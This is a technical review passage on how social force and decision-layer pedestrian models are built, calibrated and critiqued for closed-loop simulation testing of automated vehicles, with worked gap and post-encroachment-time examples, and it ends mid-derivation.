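# Social force and Markov decision process models of pedestrians in simulated tests of automated vehicles

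## Why automated vehicles are tested against simulated pedestrians

Developers test the driving software of automated vehicles both in simulation and on real roads. Some of the simulated road users are pedestrians controlled by another program, which can use a social force model or a Markov decision process model. A social force model moves a pedestrian by adding up pulls and pushes, such as the pull of a destination and the push of a nearby car. In a Markov decision process model, the pedestrian chooses actions that earn reward. The choice of model matters because a car's performance at a crossing depends partly on what the pedestrian does.

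When a car approaches a crossing without traffic lights, a pedestrian waiting there watches for signs that it is slowing down, while the car's software must judge whether the pedestrian will step out. They may collide if both go. If both wait, the car loses time, and the pedestrian may start walking just as the car sets off again. In *Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Encountering Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crossings*, Chen, Zhao and Peng (2017) chose such crossings for their test method because the right of way there is unclear.

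Ordinary encounters between pedestrians and vehicles are easy to find. Chen and colleagues used sensors on university buses to record 2,973 of them at a single crossing in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The encounters most likely to expose a fault in the software are much rarer, such as when a person misjudges the car's speed or starts, stops and starts again. A test team cannot ask volunteers to do this in front of a moving car, and waiting for it to happen by chance exposes strangers to the fault. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) gives cost and danger as the reasons for moving such tests into simulation.

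More driving does not solve the whole problem either. Baidu's robotaxis had covered more than 390 million kilometres by October 2026, yet Baidu's World Model Team (2026) still built a simulator, arguing in *Apollo World* that a recorded drive captures only one outcome. Engineers who have changed the software want to repeat an encounter with the same person at the same kerb, which they cannot do on a road.

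Companies still test automated vehicles on proving grounds and public roads as well as in simulation. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies, a small sample recruited mostly through the researchers' own contacts. The interviewees used simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for rare or hazardous ones. They used proving grounds for tests with real sensors and vehicles, and public roads for situations that the simulator might not represent.

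### What happens in a closed-loop test

In a closed-loop simulation, the vehicle and pedestrian react to each other. The simulator tracks where everyone is and generates the signals the car's sensors would pick up. The system under test, the driving software being evaluated, uses those signals to plan a movement, and the simulator moves the car accordingly. The test agents, simulated road users placed in the car's path, then respond to its new position. This cycle repeats many times a second while the simulator logs measurements.

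An open-loop test compares the path that the software proposes with the path that a recorded driver took. The software's path is never carried out, so it changes nothing in the scene. Many real accidents develop because a slightly late reaction puts the car in a worse position a second later, and an open-loop test cannot reproduce this.

A closed-loop test can be small. Wang and colleagues used one car, one pedestrian and a zebra crossing in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They tested either CARLA's built-in vehicle controller or Autoware, an open-source package for perception, planning and control. The car approached at 30 km/h, the pedestrian began 2 m back from the kerb, and the team ran each condition 20 times. They recorded collisions, whether the pedestrian crossed first, how much time separated the two, and whether the car braked harder than 2.5 m/s². There was no other traffic,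 parked van or second pedestrian, so any difference between runs had to come from the car, the pedestrian or their timing.

### Dummies, recordings and agents that react

The simplest test pedestrian is a jointed dummy that Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, sends across a test track at a set speed. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) includes an adult walking out from the near side, an adult running from the far side and a child running from behind an obstruction. It defines each scenario as a collision that happens if the car does not brake. It calculates time to collision as if the car and dummy both keep their current speeds. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) includes variations on these scenarios, such as one in which the near-side adult moves faster, at 8 km/h, but the car's behaviour still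 has no effect on the dummy.

A dummy with preset movements is a good test of emergency braking. Chen and colleagues objected that a car with a far too timid driving strategy could pass the version of this test in use in 2017 and then hold up traffic in daily use. The objection applies to any target whose movement the testers fix beforehand, because that movement never changes to exploit a car that always brakes.

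The pedestrian in a replayed recording is responding to a different car from the one under test, although the movements look more lifelike because a real person made them. Suppose the recorded pedestrian crossed just after a car passed. If the software under test approaches a little more slowly, the pedestrian still steps out at the same time as before and walks into the side of the car.

The published measurements of this effect mostly concern vehicles. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran four driving programs through 656 pairs of episodes, once with replayed traffic and once with reacting traffic. Replay produced 195 episodes with collisions that were not the tested car's fault, nearly all of them recorded vehicles running into it from behind. Reacting traffic produced nine such episodes. Collisions that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 with replay to 139 with reacting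 traffic, a difference within statistical noise. In Baidu's tests on an ordinary set of scenes, reacting agents removed 86.54% of the collisions that replay had produced, counting all types of road user together. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic, also found that replay led to many collisions once the vehicle departed from the recording. None of these figures separates out pedestrians, but a recorded pedestrian is just as unable to adjust as a recorded car.

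Fewer collisions do not prove that a test is better, because agents that always get out of the way can hide the car's mistakes. Baidu's training penalises its agents for colliding, so they have practised avoiding collisions. When the team varied the agents' assertiveness in a set of crowded scenes, the rate of collisions with the tested car was 2.1% at the most conservative setting and 15.6% at the most aggressive. Li and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving.

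Simulated pedestrians also differ in how much they react to vehicles. In *Self-aware Pedestrians Modeling for Testing Autonomous Vehicles in Simulation*, Jan, Kleen and Berns describe pedestrians who stop when their path crosses that of a nearby moving vehicle and wait for it to pass or halt. The tester can switch this behavior off to get a "childlike" pedestrian who ignores traffic. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, each pedestrian takes account of the car only once, on arrival, when the simulation draws a walking speed that suits the car's distance and speed at that moment. The pedestrian then keeps to that speed, even if the car brakes a second later.

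When a car and a pedestrian negotiate who goes first, each responds to what the other has just done. If the car slows, the pedestrian may take this as an offer and start to walk, and the car then commits to stopping because someone is on the road ahead. If the pedestrian hesitates, the car must either wait longer or move off. The movements of a dummy or a recorded pedestrian are fixed before the test begins, so the tester learns how the car responds to a given movement but not how the car's own behaviour would have changed it.

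Li and colleagues tested whether simulated pedestrians respond to a car by varying the car's behavior. A scripted pedestrian, which starts at a fixed time or distance, never entered the road earlier when the car yielded. It also set off when a car was on a parallel road. The team's own agent calculates a probability of stepping out from the traffic gap, the waiting time, whether the car is yielding and a few other quantities. It entered earlier in 92% of the cases in which the car yielded. However, the recordings used to estimate the other effects contained few yielding cars, so the team assumed the strength of this effect, and the agent enters earlier by design. The comparison shows that a reactive agent lets a test include this interaction, but not how often real pedestrians would enter earlier when a car yields.

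### Three measures of an encounter

A car moving at 10 m/s is 30 m from the conflict point, where its path crosses a pedestrian's. Its time to arrival (TTA), one of the usual measures, is the time it would take to reach that point at its present speed, here 3 s. The pedestrian is 2.8 m from the same point and would reach it in 2 s at a walking speed of 1.4 m/s.

If the pedestrian sets off at once and the car keeps its speed, the pedestrian passes the conflict point after 2 s and the car after 3 s. Deciding to cross before the approaching vehicle arrives is called gap acceptance. The post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user passing the conflict point and the other passing it. Here it is 1 s, if both are treated as points without width. Wang and colleagues treat a PET under 1.5 s as unsafe. If the car instead brakes gently from the start, at 1.6 m/s², it arrives after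 5 s and the PET is 3 s. If the pedestrian rejects the gap, lets the car go by at full speed and steps off as it passes, the PET is 2 s.

Each measure has a limitation. TTA is a prediction that becomes outdated as soon as the car brakes. A long PET may mean that the car left a comfortable margin or that it stopped much too early, so when Wang and colleagues tuned a vehicle controller, they required a minimum PET rather than maximizing it. They score gap acceptance by its outcome, so a pedestrian who starts crossing only after the car has clearly stopped counts the same as one who dashes in front of it. They also used TTA to set up their tests, placing the pedestrian when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 s away, or 50 to 150 m at 30 km/h.

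### The CARLA walker

The CARLA simulator's default pedestrian controller, the CARLA walker, essentially follows a route. CARLA finds a path across a map of walkable ground and moves the walker along it, treating vehicles as obstacles. It chooses at random which walkers may cross the road. A parameter in CARLA's *Navigation.cpp* sets the share allowed to cross, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In a newer version of the controller, described in CARLA's *WalkerController.h* (2026), the simulator makes this random choice once for each walker and uses a default walking speed of 1.39 m/s.

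CARLA's *WalkerManager.cpp* (2026) inserts a stop where a walker's route leaves the pavement for the road, and CARLA's *WalkerEvent.cpp* (2026) controls when the walker crosses. The walker waits while the nearest traffic light shows green or yellow to the cars. It then checks for a vehicle within 6 m in the direction of the far side, and crosses if there is none. If the way has not cleared after 60 s, the walker gets a new route to a random destination.

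The call for that last check includes a distance and a direction but no speed or time gap. The check misses the car in the example above, which is 30 m away and 3 s from the crossing point. When the car comes within 6 m, it is 0.6 s away. Wang and colleagues say the controller has no decision making, no prediction of vehicle motion and no behavioural model of road crossing. The stop at the kerb is only a slight exception, because a rule based on proximity cannot distinguish a safe gap from a dangerous one.

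### Is crossing a road a reflex or a decision?

Social force models and Markov decision process models start from different ideas of what a pedestrian is doing. Helbing and Molnár drew this distinction in the paper that introduced the social force model, *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995). In a simple or standard situation, such as ordinary pedestrian motion, a person reacts automatically, by "reflex". These reactions are well predictable, and a social force model can describe them. In a complex or new situation, such as choosing a destination, a person weighs alternatives before reacting. An observer can predict the reaction only as a probability, and the modeller needs decision theory. A Markov decision process is a decision-theoretic model in which a decision maker picks actions according to the situation and the reward they bring.

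Helbing and Molnár argued that pedestrians can react by reflex because they have met the usual situations so often that they have learned which reaction works best. A modeller can therefore put the rules of walking directly into an equation of motion, without modelling deliberation. Their simulations showed people passing one another on a walkway and through a narrow door, but included no vehicles.

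Crossing a road is familiar to almost everyone, which is a reason to treat it as a reflex. When the nearest car is 18 s away, a pedestrian has little to weigh up and just walks. But when the car is 3 s away, going and waiting are both defensible, and people differ over which to do. The better choice depends on whether the car will brake, which the pedestrian cannot observe in advance. If the car has no human driver, past experience of drivers may also be a poor guide, and the situation begins to look new in Helbing and Molnár's sense.

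The social force model includes a random term for cases in which two alternatives are equally good, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. The choice hardly matters at an obstacle, since either side gets the walker past it, but it matters a great deal at the kerb, where one alternative puts the walker in front of a car.

Tests by Li and colleagues offer some evidence that social forces alone are not enough to model a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. Their social force pedestrian reacted to only 20% of the changes they made to the car's behaviour, and it never entered the road earlier when the car gave way. However, they tested only one implementation and were presenting a competing model, and a better-tuned social force model might do better. Their own model divides crossing much as Helbing and Molnár divided behaviour in general. One layer determines when the pedestrian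 steps off the kerb, and another turns that decision into walking.

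## How the social force model moves a pedestrian

A social force model represents a pedestrian as a moving point and supplies that point's acceleration at every instant. Helbing and Molnár built the original version on an idea of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who explained changes in behaviour by social fields. Nothing in the surroundings physically pushes the pedestrian. Each force stands for a motive, such as getting to the far pavement or keeping clear of a wall, and the pedestrian's own legs produce the movement. Since all these motives act on a person at the same moment, Helbing and Molnár simply add them up:

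acceleration = drive + repulsion from people + repulsion from borders + attraction + random fluctuation

A simulator works out this sum, changes the pedestrian's velocity accordingly, moves the point a small step and starts again.

### The terms of the 1995 equation

The drive brings the pedestrian towards a desired velocity:

drive = (v₀e − v) / τ

Here v₀ is the desired speed, e is an arrow of length one pointing to the next corner of the route, v is the current velocity, and τ (tau) is the relaxation time, which sets how quickly the pedestrian returns to the desired velocity. Helbing and Molnár drew the desired speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.34 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.26 m/s, and set τ to 0.5 s.

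A pedestrian with the mean desired speed who starts from rest initially accelerates at 1.34/0.5 = 2.68 m/s². The acceleration shrinks as the speed grows, so the pedestrian reaches about 0.85 m/s after 0.5 s and 1.16 m/s after 1 s, then gradually approaches 1.34 m/s. This pedestrian ends up half a second behind someone who walks at full speed from the first instant, which is enough to change the result of a test. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 2.8 m from the conflict point and a car 3 s away, an instantaneous start gave a PET of 1 s. With a relaxation time τ of 0.5 s, the walk takes 2.5 s instead of 2 s, and the PET halves. The relaxation time also determines how sharply the pedestrian turns, and Helbing and Molnár note that smaller values make people walk more aggressively.

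Other people repel the pedestrian with a strength that falls exponentially with distance. For someone standing still, the published values give a repulsion of 7 m/s² × exp(−distance/0.3 m), or 1.3 m/s² when the two centres are half a metre apart and 0.25 m/s² at one metre. A moving person needs room for the next steps, so Helbing and Molnár stretched the repulsive field into an ellipse that depends on how far the person will walk in 2 s. A person 3 m away who is walking straight at the pedestrian at 1.34 m/s produces the same repulsive potential as a person standing 1 m away.

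Repulsion from borders falls more steeply with distance. With the published values, it is 4.1 m/s² at half a metre from a wall and 0.34 m/s² at one metre. Helbing and Molnár count streets among the borders that people keep away from. This is sensible on a pavement but causes a problem at a crossing, because a pedestrian who walks straight towards the kerb stops about 0.6 m short of it, where the repulsion equals the strongest possible drive of 2.68 m/s², and stays there even if the road is empty. A simulated pedestrian can cross only if the kerb is removed from the list of borders, but then none of the remaining terms makes the pedestrian wait until the road is clear.

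Attraction works like repulsion with the sign reversed. Helbing and Molnár meant it to represent the pull of friends, street artists and shop windows, and made it fade with time as interest declines. They also gave the pedestrian a 200° field of view and halved the effect of anything outside it. A car approaching on a road at right angles to the pedestrian's path is just inside this field and has its full effect, while a car turning in from behind the pedestrian's shoulder has half.

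The random term breaks ties and also represents accidental or deliberate departures from the usual rules of walking. The model caps a pedestrian's speed at 1.3 times the desired speed, or 1.74 m/s for the average pedestrian, so with these settings nobody can run out of a car's way.

### What the original simulations reproduced

Helbing and Molnár used the equation to simulate crowds, leaving out attraction and random fluctuation for simplicity. Simulated pedestrians entered a walkway 10 m wide and 50 m long from both ends at random positions. Above a certain density, they formed lanes of people walking the same way, as observers had reported from real walkways. The number of lanes increased linearly with the width of the walkway, to about four at 10 m. In a second simulation, two groups tried to pass through a narrow door in opposite directions. One group streamed through for a while, until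 pressure from the other group stopped it and the direction changed.

The lanes and turn-taking impressed people because nobody had programmed them. But both are patterns that many pedestrians form together, and they only loosely constrain the path of any one pedestrian. Chraibi, Seyfried and Schadschneider (2010), in *Generalized Centrifugal Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics*, observe that most force-based models reproduce lanes and clogging at exits, and that modellers often have to change the parameters when they change the geometry. Helbing and Molnár chose parameter values compatible with empirical data but did not fit them to individual trajectories. Lanes on a walkway are therefore poor evidence of how close a pedestrian will let a vehicle come.

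### Adding a car

The simplest way to bring in a vehicle is one more repulsive force. For a crossing without signals or markings, Yang, Redmill and Özgüner (2020), in *A Multi-State Social Force Based Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, use

vehicle force = A × exp(−b × d)

where d is the distance from the pedestrian to the nearest point of the car's outline, less a buffer. The force points from that nearest point to the pedestrian. They set A to 200, b to 2.6 per metre and the pedestrian's mass to 80 kg. At the edge of the buffer the acceleration is then 200/80 = 2.5 m/s². One metre further out it is about 0.19 m/s², and two metres out about 0.01 m/s².

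The driving force in this crossing model is stronger than in the 1995 model. Its gain of 300 corresponds to a relaxation time of 80/300, or about 0.27 s. Without the cap of 5 m/s², a pedestrian at rest who wants to walk at 1.4 m/s would initially accelerate at 5.25 m/s². So even at the edge of the buffer, the car's repulsive force is only about half as strong as the driving force on a pedestrian starting from rest.

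The size of the buffer differs between the group's papers. In the crossing model as printed, it consists of the pedestrian's radius, 0.27 m, and a fixed extension of the car's outline, with no term for speed. For details, that paper refers to an earlier one on crowds in open space, *A Social Force Based Pedestrian Motion Model Considering Multi-Pedestrian Interaction* (Yang, Özgüner and Redmill, 2020), which fitted the outline to people walking around a slow vehicle in a parking lot. In the earlier model, the outline extends 0.215 m on all sides and another 0.51 m in front, and it grows ahead of the vehicle by 1.39 m for every metre per second of speed, the distance the vehicle covers in 1.39 seconds. The earlier force is also stronger, with A at 778.

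Neither version can by itself make a person wait for a fast car. With the fixed buffer, a car moving at 10 m/s covers the last metre before the buffer reaches the pedestrian in a tenth of a second. The total push over the whole approach, up to that moment, changes the pedestrian's velocity by about 0.1 m/s. The push is also in the wrong direction, because the line from the nearest point of the car to a person ahead of it runs mainly along the road and hardly at all back towards the kerb.

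The growing buffer makes the force act earlier, but still too late to keep the pedestrian at the kerb. At 10 m/s the buffer would reach 14.7 m ahead of the bumper, a distance the car covers in about a second and a half. When the car is 30 m away, a pedestrian at the kerb is more than 15 m outside the buffer, where the force is practically nil, and so starts to cross. By the time the buffer reaches the crossing point, the pedestrian has walked about 1.9 m of the 2.8 m. A force of this range can hurry or deflect someone already in the road. Yang and colleagues therefore use a separate rule about acceptable gaps to decide when the pedestrian waits, and apply the vehicle force only while the pedestrian is crossing.

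The 10 m/s in this calculation is also far above the vehicle speeds the parking-lot model was meant for. Yang and colleagues restricted the model to vehicles slower than 4 m/s, and the vehicle in their recordings averaged 3 m/s. They did give the pedestrian some ability to escape by raising its maximum speed from 1.7 to 2.5 m/s and its maximum acceleration from 2.5 to 5 m/s² when the vehicle force is strong.

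### Pushing sideways instead of away

Other versions of the vehicle force reach further ahead and push in a more useful direction. In an early version, from *Social Force Based Microscopic Modeling of Vehicle-Crowd Interaction* (Yang, Özgüner and Redmill, 2018), the force extends 12 m ahead, plus one metre for every metre per second of vehicle speed, and pushes people mostly sideways. It halves with every 2.8 m of distance to the side. In the same group's crossing model two years later, it halves every 0.27 m, so its sideways reach fell about tenfold. The group had tuned the first version by watching animations and judging whether the movement looked right.

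*Sub-Goal Social Force Model for Collective Pedestrian Motion Under Vehicle Influence* (Yang, Johora and colleagues, 2021) splits the total force into a reactive and a proactive part. The reactive part of the vehicle force pushes the pedestrian purely sideways, out of the vehicle's path. It has full strength along the body of the vehicle and over a zone in front whose length is the vehicle's speed times a look-ahead time, then fades to zero over a short distance.

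The proactive part replaces the constant pull of the destination with a temporary goal, chosen at every step. The model considers about 80 to 120 directions spread around the direction of the destination and checks whether people or vehicles block each one, using their current and expected positions. It then picks the free direction closest to the destination. If every direction is blocked, it picks the closest one that does not enter the zone in front of the vehicle. If they all enter that zone, it picks whichever of the two outermost directions is closer to the pedestrian's current heading. In the simulations, some pedestrians sped up to clear the vehicle. Others moved slowly alongside its path until it had passed, which Yang and colleagues regard as yielding.

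*Study on Collision Avoidance Behavior* (2025) reports from video that pedestrians who reject the gap in front of a car often walk towards its rear, so that they can start crossing as soon as it has passed. A force that only pushes people away from the car cannot produce this, so the model has two vehicle forces. One acts at right angles to the car's direction of travel, falls off exponentially, and applies within a conflict distance of 7 m plus 1.5 m for every metre per second of speed. The other acts along the road, falls off linearly over 7 m, and guides the pedestrian round the back of the car if the next gap in the traffic is large enough to accept.

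| Vehicle force | Reach ahead at 10 m/s | Direction | How the team set the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2018 crowd model | 22 m | Sideways, up to 30° forwards | Visual inspection |
| Yang and colleagues, parking-lot model | 14.7 m, then a steep fall | Away from the nearest point of the outline | Fit to 96 trajectories |
| Yang and colleagues, crossing model | About 0.5 m, then a steep fall | Away from the nearest point of the outline | By hand, from earlier papers |
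| Yang and colleagues, sub-goal model | 20 m, then a 0.5 m fade | Sideways | Fit to three datasets |
| *Study on Collision Avoidance Behavior* | 22 m, measured from the car's rear | Sideways, plus a force along the road | By hand, from observed behaviour |

The long reach in the last two rows applies only along the road. To the side, the sub-goal force drops to about 3% of its value within a metre and the 2025 force to about 8%, so neither has much effect on a person standing well back at the kerb, however long the zone in front of the car. That person's movement depends instead on the choice of a temporary goal in one model and the judgement of gaps in the other.

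### Fitting the forces to recorded paths

Calibration means adjusting the parameters until simulated pedestrians follow the paths of recorded ones. For the parking-lot model, Yang and colleagues filmed volunteers from a drone while a vehicle approached them from the front, from behind and from the side. They first fitted the forces between people, using 80 trajectories recorded without a vehicle. They then held those values fixed and fitted the vehicle force to 96 trajectories recorded with a vehicle. Fitting everything at once might have distorted the forces between people to compensate for a poor vehicle force.

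Yang and colleagues searched for parameters with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate parameter sets, discards the worst, and recombines and randomly alters the rest. The fit stopped improving after about 20 generations. The mean squared position error was 1.0 m² without a vehicle and 4.2 m² with one, which correspond to typical errors of roughly 1 m and 2 m. An error of 2 m is large compared with the 3.2 m lanes in the crossing model. Yang and colleagues also checked the fit on the same recordings they had used to produce it, and the volunteers were mostly college students. They suggest that a single set of parameters for every person and every angle of approach may be too crude.

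Yang and colleagues calibrated the sub-goal model on three datasets. HBS records a shared street at a railway station in Hamburg (199 pedestrian samples), CITR records controlled experiments at Ohio State University (208), and DUT records a Chinese campus with a shared roundabout and a crosswalk where the right of way is unmarked (584). They compared the model with two others. One is an ordinary social force model, in which the car is a rectangular obstacle that also covers its predicted positions. In the other, the pedestrian walks to the destination at constant velocity and ignores everyone. Each cell in the table below shows the average position error, scaled to a walk of 5 s, and the share of the simulated path that overlaps the vehicle.

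| Model | HBS | CITR | DUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.90 m, 2.3% | 0.38 m, 2.0% | 0.31 m, 2.6% |
| Ordinary social force | 0.90 m, 0.9% | 0.46 m, 0.3% | 0.54 m, 0.9% |
| Sub-goal, one parameter set | 0.85 m, 0.2% | 0.41 m, 0.1% | 0.60 m, 0.5% |
| Sub-goal, three groups of pedestrians | 0.78 m, 0.2% | 0.39 m, 0.1% | 0.59 m, 0.5% |

On two of the three datasets, the constant-velocity model, which ignores the car, follows the recorded paths more closely than any of the force models. This is plausible because all the models received the person's average walking speed and a destination extrapolated from the end of the recorded path, and many people in the recordings walked nearly straight. Yang and colleagues exclude the constant-velocity model from their main comparison because its pedestrians walk through the vehicle more often, which a test agent must not do. But a low average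 position error doesn't show that a model responds well to cars, since a model that doesn't respond to them at all can achieve one.

The fitted values may also be unreliable. With one parameter set per dataset, the look-ahead time was 2.00 s and the fade distance 0.50 m in all three places. Such exact agreement between a German street, an American experiment and a Chinese campus suggests that the search hit a preset limit or never left its starting point, so the 2 s may reflect the researchers' settings more than the pedestrians' behavior. The vehicle in these fits also followed its recorded path regardless of what the simulated pedestrian did. The calibration therefore covers how pedestrians respond to a vehicle but not how the vehicle responds to them, and it does so at low speeds, since the vehicles in HBS and CITR moved slowly.

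There is less evidence for the 2025 model. *Study on Collision Avoidance Behavior* compares it with a rival force model on four pedestrians from DUT. The error in average speed fell from 39.9% to 13.4% for the first pedestrian and by smaller amounts for the second and third, but rose from 2.4% to 5.0% for the fourth. The parameters came partly from statistics on the same dataset. The comparison shows that walking round the back of a car can be simulated, but four pedestrians are too few to establish which model is better.

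### Backward steps and overlapping bodies

Force models give pedestrians inertia, as in physics, and this produces some behaviour that no real pedestrian shows. Simulated people bounce back from obstacles and walk backwards if the repulsion is strong, and walk into each other if it is weak. Chraibi and colleagues measured this trade-off by simulating 35 people leaving a 4 m by 4 m room through a 1.2 m exit, in 200 runs with different starting positions. Stronger repulsion reduced the overlap between bodies but increased backward movement, and no setting removed both.

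Chraibi and colleagues correct the model by changing both the pedestrian's shape and the repulsive force. Each pedestrian becomes an ellipse that grows longer with speed, to make room for the stride, and narrower, because people sway less when they walk fast. The repulsion increases with the pedestrian's desired speed. They choose the repulsion strength at which the curves for overlap and backward movement cross, which leaves a little of each.

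Kretz (2015), in *On Oscillations in the Social Force Model*, argues that modellers can eliminate the oscillations, contrary to the common view that they can only make them small. He considers a pedestrian walking straight towards another who is standing still. A is the repulsion at contact (now an acceleration), and B is the distance over which the repulsion fades. The walker stops before touching the other pedestrian only if A × τ is greater than v₀, and comes to rest without oscillating only if 4 × v₀ × τ is no greater than B. The second condition follows from treating the walker near the stopping point as a damped spring, which overshoots when the damping is too weak.

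Few published parameter sets meet both conditions. In Kretz's survey, the two sets with experimental or assumed values for all four quantities easily meet the first condition but fall far short of the second. With the 1995 values of v₀ and τ, the repulsion would have to fade over at least 2.7 m, but Helbing and Molnár used 0.3 m. Kretz concedes that the range of workable values is small for the simplest form of the force. His result is compatible with that of Chraibi and colleagues because they varied only the strength of the force, in a crowd, while he could choose its range and the relaxation time for a single encounter.

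The same conditions apply to a person who walks straight at a stationary car, and the crossing model fails both. Its A × τ is 0.67 m/s, less than half the desired speed of 1.4 m/s, so the car's repulsion doesn't balance the drive until the pedestrian is 0.29 m inside the buffer. With the outline extension from the parking-lot model, the pedestrian's centre would then be 0.20 m from the bodywork. This is less than the body's radius of 0.27 m, so a simulator that checks for overlap would log a collision. The second condition requires a fade distance of at least 1.5 m, and the model has 0.38 m.

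A related fault appears when a pedestrian waits at a kerb. Kretz shows that a pedestrian who has to stop at a point, but whose desired velocity always points there at a constant speed, overshoots it and then oscillates around it forever in shrinking loops. With the 1995 values, the first overshoot is about 0.2 m. At the edge of a road, a car's prediction software could mistake this for a first step into the lane. Lowering the desired speed near the goal, as real people do, fixes the problem, and the models by Yang and his co-authors all contain a term for this. Kretz adds that real people also sway a little when they stand, so very small loops do no harm.

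*Modifications of the Helbing-Molnár-Farkas-Vicsek Social Force Model for Pedestrian Evolution* describes an integration algorithm that keeps pedestrians from overlapping and allows more realistic parameter values, but requires more features and parameters.

### Distance or time to collision

All the repulsive forces so far depend mainly on distance, with speed only adjusting the shape of a zone, but there is good evidence that people respond to something else. Karamouzas, Skinner and Guy (2014), in *Universal power law governing pedestrian interactions*, analysed 1,146 trajectories from outdoor spaces and 354 from crowds passing through bottlenecks. They compared how often each distance between two pedestrians occurred with how often it would occur if the two ignored each other. If a distance is rarer than expected, people are avoiding it.

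At a given distance, how strongly two pedestrians avoided each other depended heavily on how fast they were approaching. People walking side by side tolerated small distances that people on a collision course avoided. When Karamouzas and colleagues replaced distance with time to collision at the current velocities, the curves for different approach speeds coincided. The strength of avoidance, which they express as an energy, rose with the inverse square of the time to collision, so halving the time quadrupled it. It levelled off below about 0.2 s, probably because of human reaction time, and they put its outer limit at about 3 s.

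They then turned this law into a force, added the usual driving force, and ran simulations. The simulated crowds formed lanes and clogged at bottlenecks, as in the older models. They also reproduced the measured dependence on time to collision, which a purely distance-based force did not. Two different force laws therefore produce lanes, which is a further reason not to rely on lane formation as a test.

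The difference would be large for cars. A force with a fixed buffer is the same for a car 14 m away whether the car is moving at 2 m/s or 10 m/s. On a head-on course, the slower car is 7 s from a collision and the faster car 1.4 s, and the law of Karamouzas and colleagues gives the faster car an avoidance energy about 160 times as high. The parking-lot, sub-goal and 2025 models roughly approximate this effect with zones that grow with vehicle speed. It is not known whether the law holds for cars, since the data contain only pedestrians, who move at similar speeds and do each other little harm when they bump.

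Even a force based on time to collision does not make a pedestrian wait at the kerb. A person standing there is not on a collision course with a car in the lane, so the time to collision is infinite and the force is zero until the person takes the first step. To keep the person there while the car passes, the modeller has to add a decision about when to cross.

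## How a decision to cross is added to the forces

The summed forces change a pedestrian's velocity gradually, but a person at a kerb either crosses or waits. Modellers therefore add a decision layer above the forces. This layer chooses the pedestrian's next action, and the forces turn that choice into movement. Prédhumeau, Mancheva and colleagues (2022) argue in *Agent-Based Modeling for Predicting Pedestrian Trajectories Around an Autonomous Vehicle* that forces alone cannot represent discrete actions, such as running across in front of a car or stopping to let it pass.

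In *A Hierarchical Pedestrian Behavior Model to Generate Realistic Human Behavior*, Larter, Queiroz and colleagues (2022) point out that engineers also need to put particular actions into a test, such as a person running into the road, and that most existing models don't let them do this.

Real people also cross in distinct phases. Gorrini, Crociani and colleagues (2017), in *Crossing Behaviour of Social Groups*, filmed a crossing without signals in Milan for 73 minutes and tracked 49 adults. Adults walking alone moved along the pavement at 1.28 m/s, slowed to 0.94 m/s while they judged the traffic, and sped up to 1.35 m/s to cross. Judging the traffic took 2.8 s on average.

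### Five phases and one threshold

The 2020 crossing model by Yang and colleagues controls the forces with a state machine, which is a set of named phases with rules for moving between them.

| Phase | What the pedestrian does | Active forces | Next phase starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initialising | Receives a desired speed and a gap threshold | None | Both values are set |
| Approaching | Walks to a waiting area 0.5 m from the road | Destination | The pedestrian reaches the waiting area |
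| Waiting | Compares the gap with the threshold | Destination | The gap exceeds the threshold |
| Crossing | Heads for a destination on the far side | Destination and vehicle | The pedestrian leaves the car's lane |
| Finishing | Walks on to the destination | Destination | The walk ends |

The gap is the car's time to arrival. The simulator updates it continuously but draws the threshold only once for each pedestrian. A waiting pedestrian can therefore set off either because the car has gone by or because it has slowed enough to lengthen the gap.

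In the waiting phase, the destination is the waiting area, so the destination force holds the pedestrian there and no new force is needed to keep them at the kerb. When the gap becomes long enough, the state machine moves the destination to the other side of the road, and the same force pulls the pedestrian across.

The simulated pedestrian's approach to the road is less lifelike. Its desired speed falls as it nears a destination, reaching 45% of the normal value at half a metre, and it judges the gap in traffic only after arriving. People in Milan judged the gap while walking and slowed only to about three quarters of their walking speed. The simulated pedestrian therefore starts crossing more slowly than many real pedestrians would.

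During the crossing phase, the model raises the pedestrian's desired speed if the car would reach the crossing point before the pedestrian, walking at the current desired speed, reached the far edge of the car's lane. The new desired speed is the pedestrian's remaining distance divided by the car's time to the crossing point. For example, a pedestrian who has just entered the 3.2 m lane at 1.4 m/s needs 2.3 s to cross it. If the car is 2 s away, the desired speed rises to 1.6 m/s. If the car is 1 s away, it rises to 3.2 m/s, but the model caps pedestrians at 2.5 m/s, so the pedestrian is still in the lane when the car arrives, unless the car brakes.

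Even when the pedestrian can reach the new speed, the rule leaves no margin, because that speed brings the pedestrian to the lane's far edge just as the car arrives. The state machine also has no transition from crossing to waiting, so a pedestrian who has misjudged the car can hurry, or swerve under the vehicle force, but cannot decide to return to the kerb.

### An encounter in which both give way

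Yang and colleagues illustrate the model with a car that starts 16.5 m from the crossing point at 10 m/s, a gap of 1.65 s. The pedestrian has a desired speed of 1.59 m/s and a threshold of 4.27 s, and so intends to wait. The car's software, which has no access to this intention, predicts that the pedestrian will keep walking at the last observed velocity, which leads into the lane, so the car starts to brake.

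*Effect of Pedestrian and Crowds on Vehicle Motion and Traffic Flow* (Hejase, Saim and colleagues, 2023), a project report by the same group, gives the car's speed and the gap frame by frame. After 0.5 s the car has slowed to 9.01 m/s, but the gap has shrunk to 1.29 s. At 2.2 s the car is moving at 0.79 m/s and the gap is 4.06 s, still just short of the threshold. The pedestrian sets off moments later. By 3.2 s the car has stopped, the gap is infinite and the pedestrian is crossing.

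The gap shrinks at first because distance and speed fall together. Suppose the car brakes steadily from the start so as to stop 3 m short of the crossing point, which takes 3.7 m/s². At any speed v on the way down, the gap is

gap = 3/v + v/(2 × 3.7)

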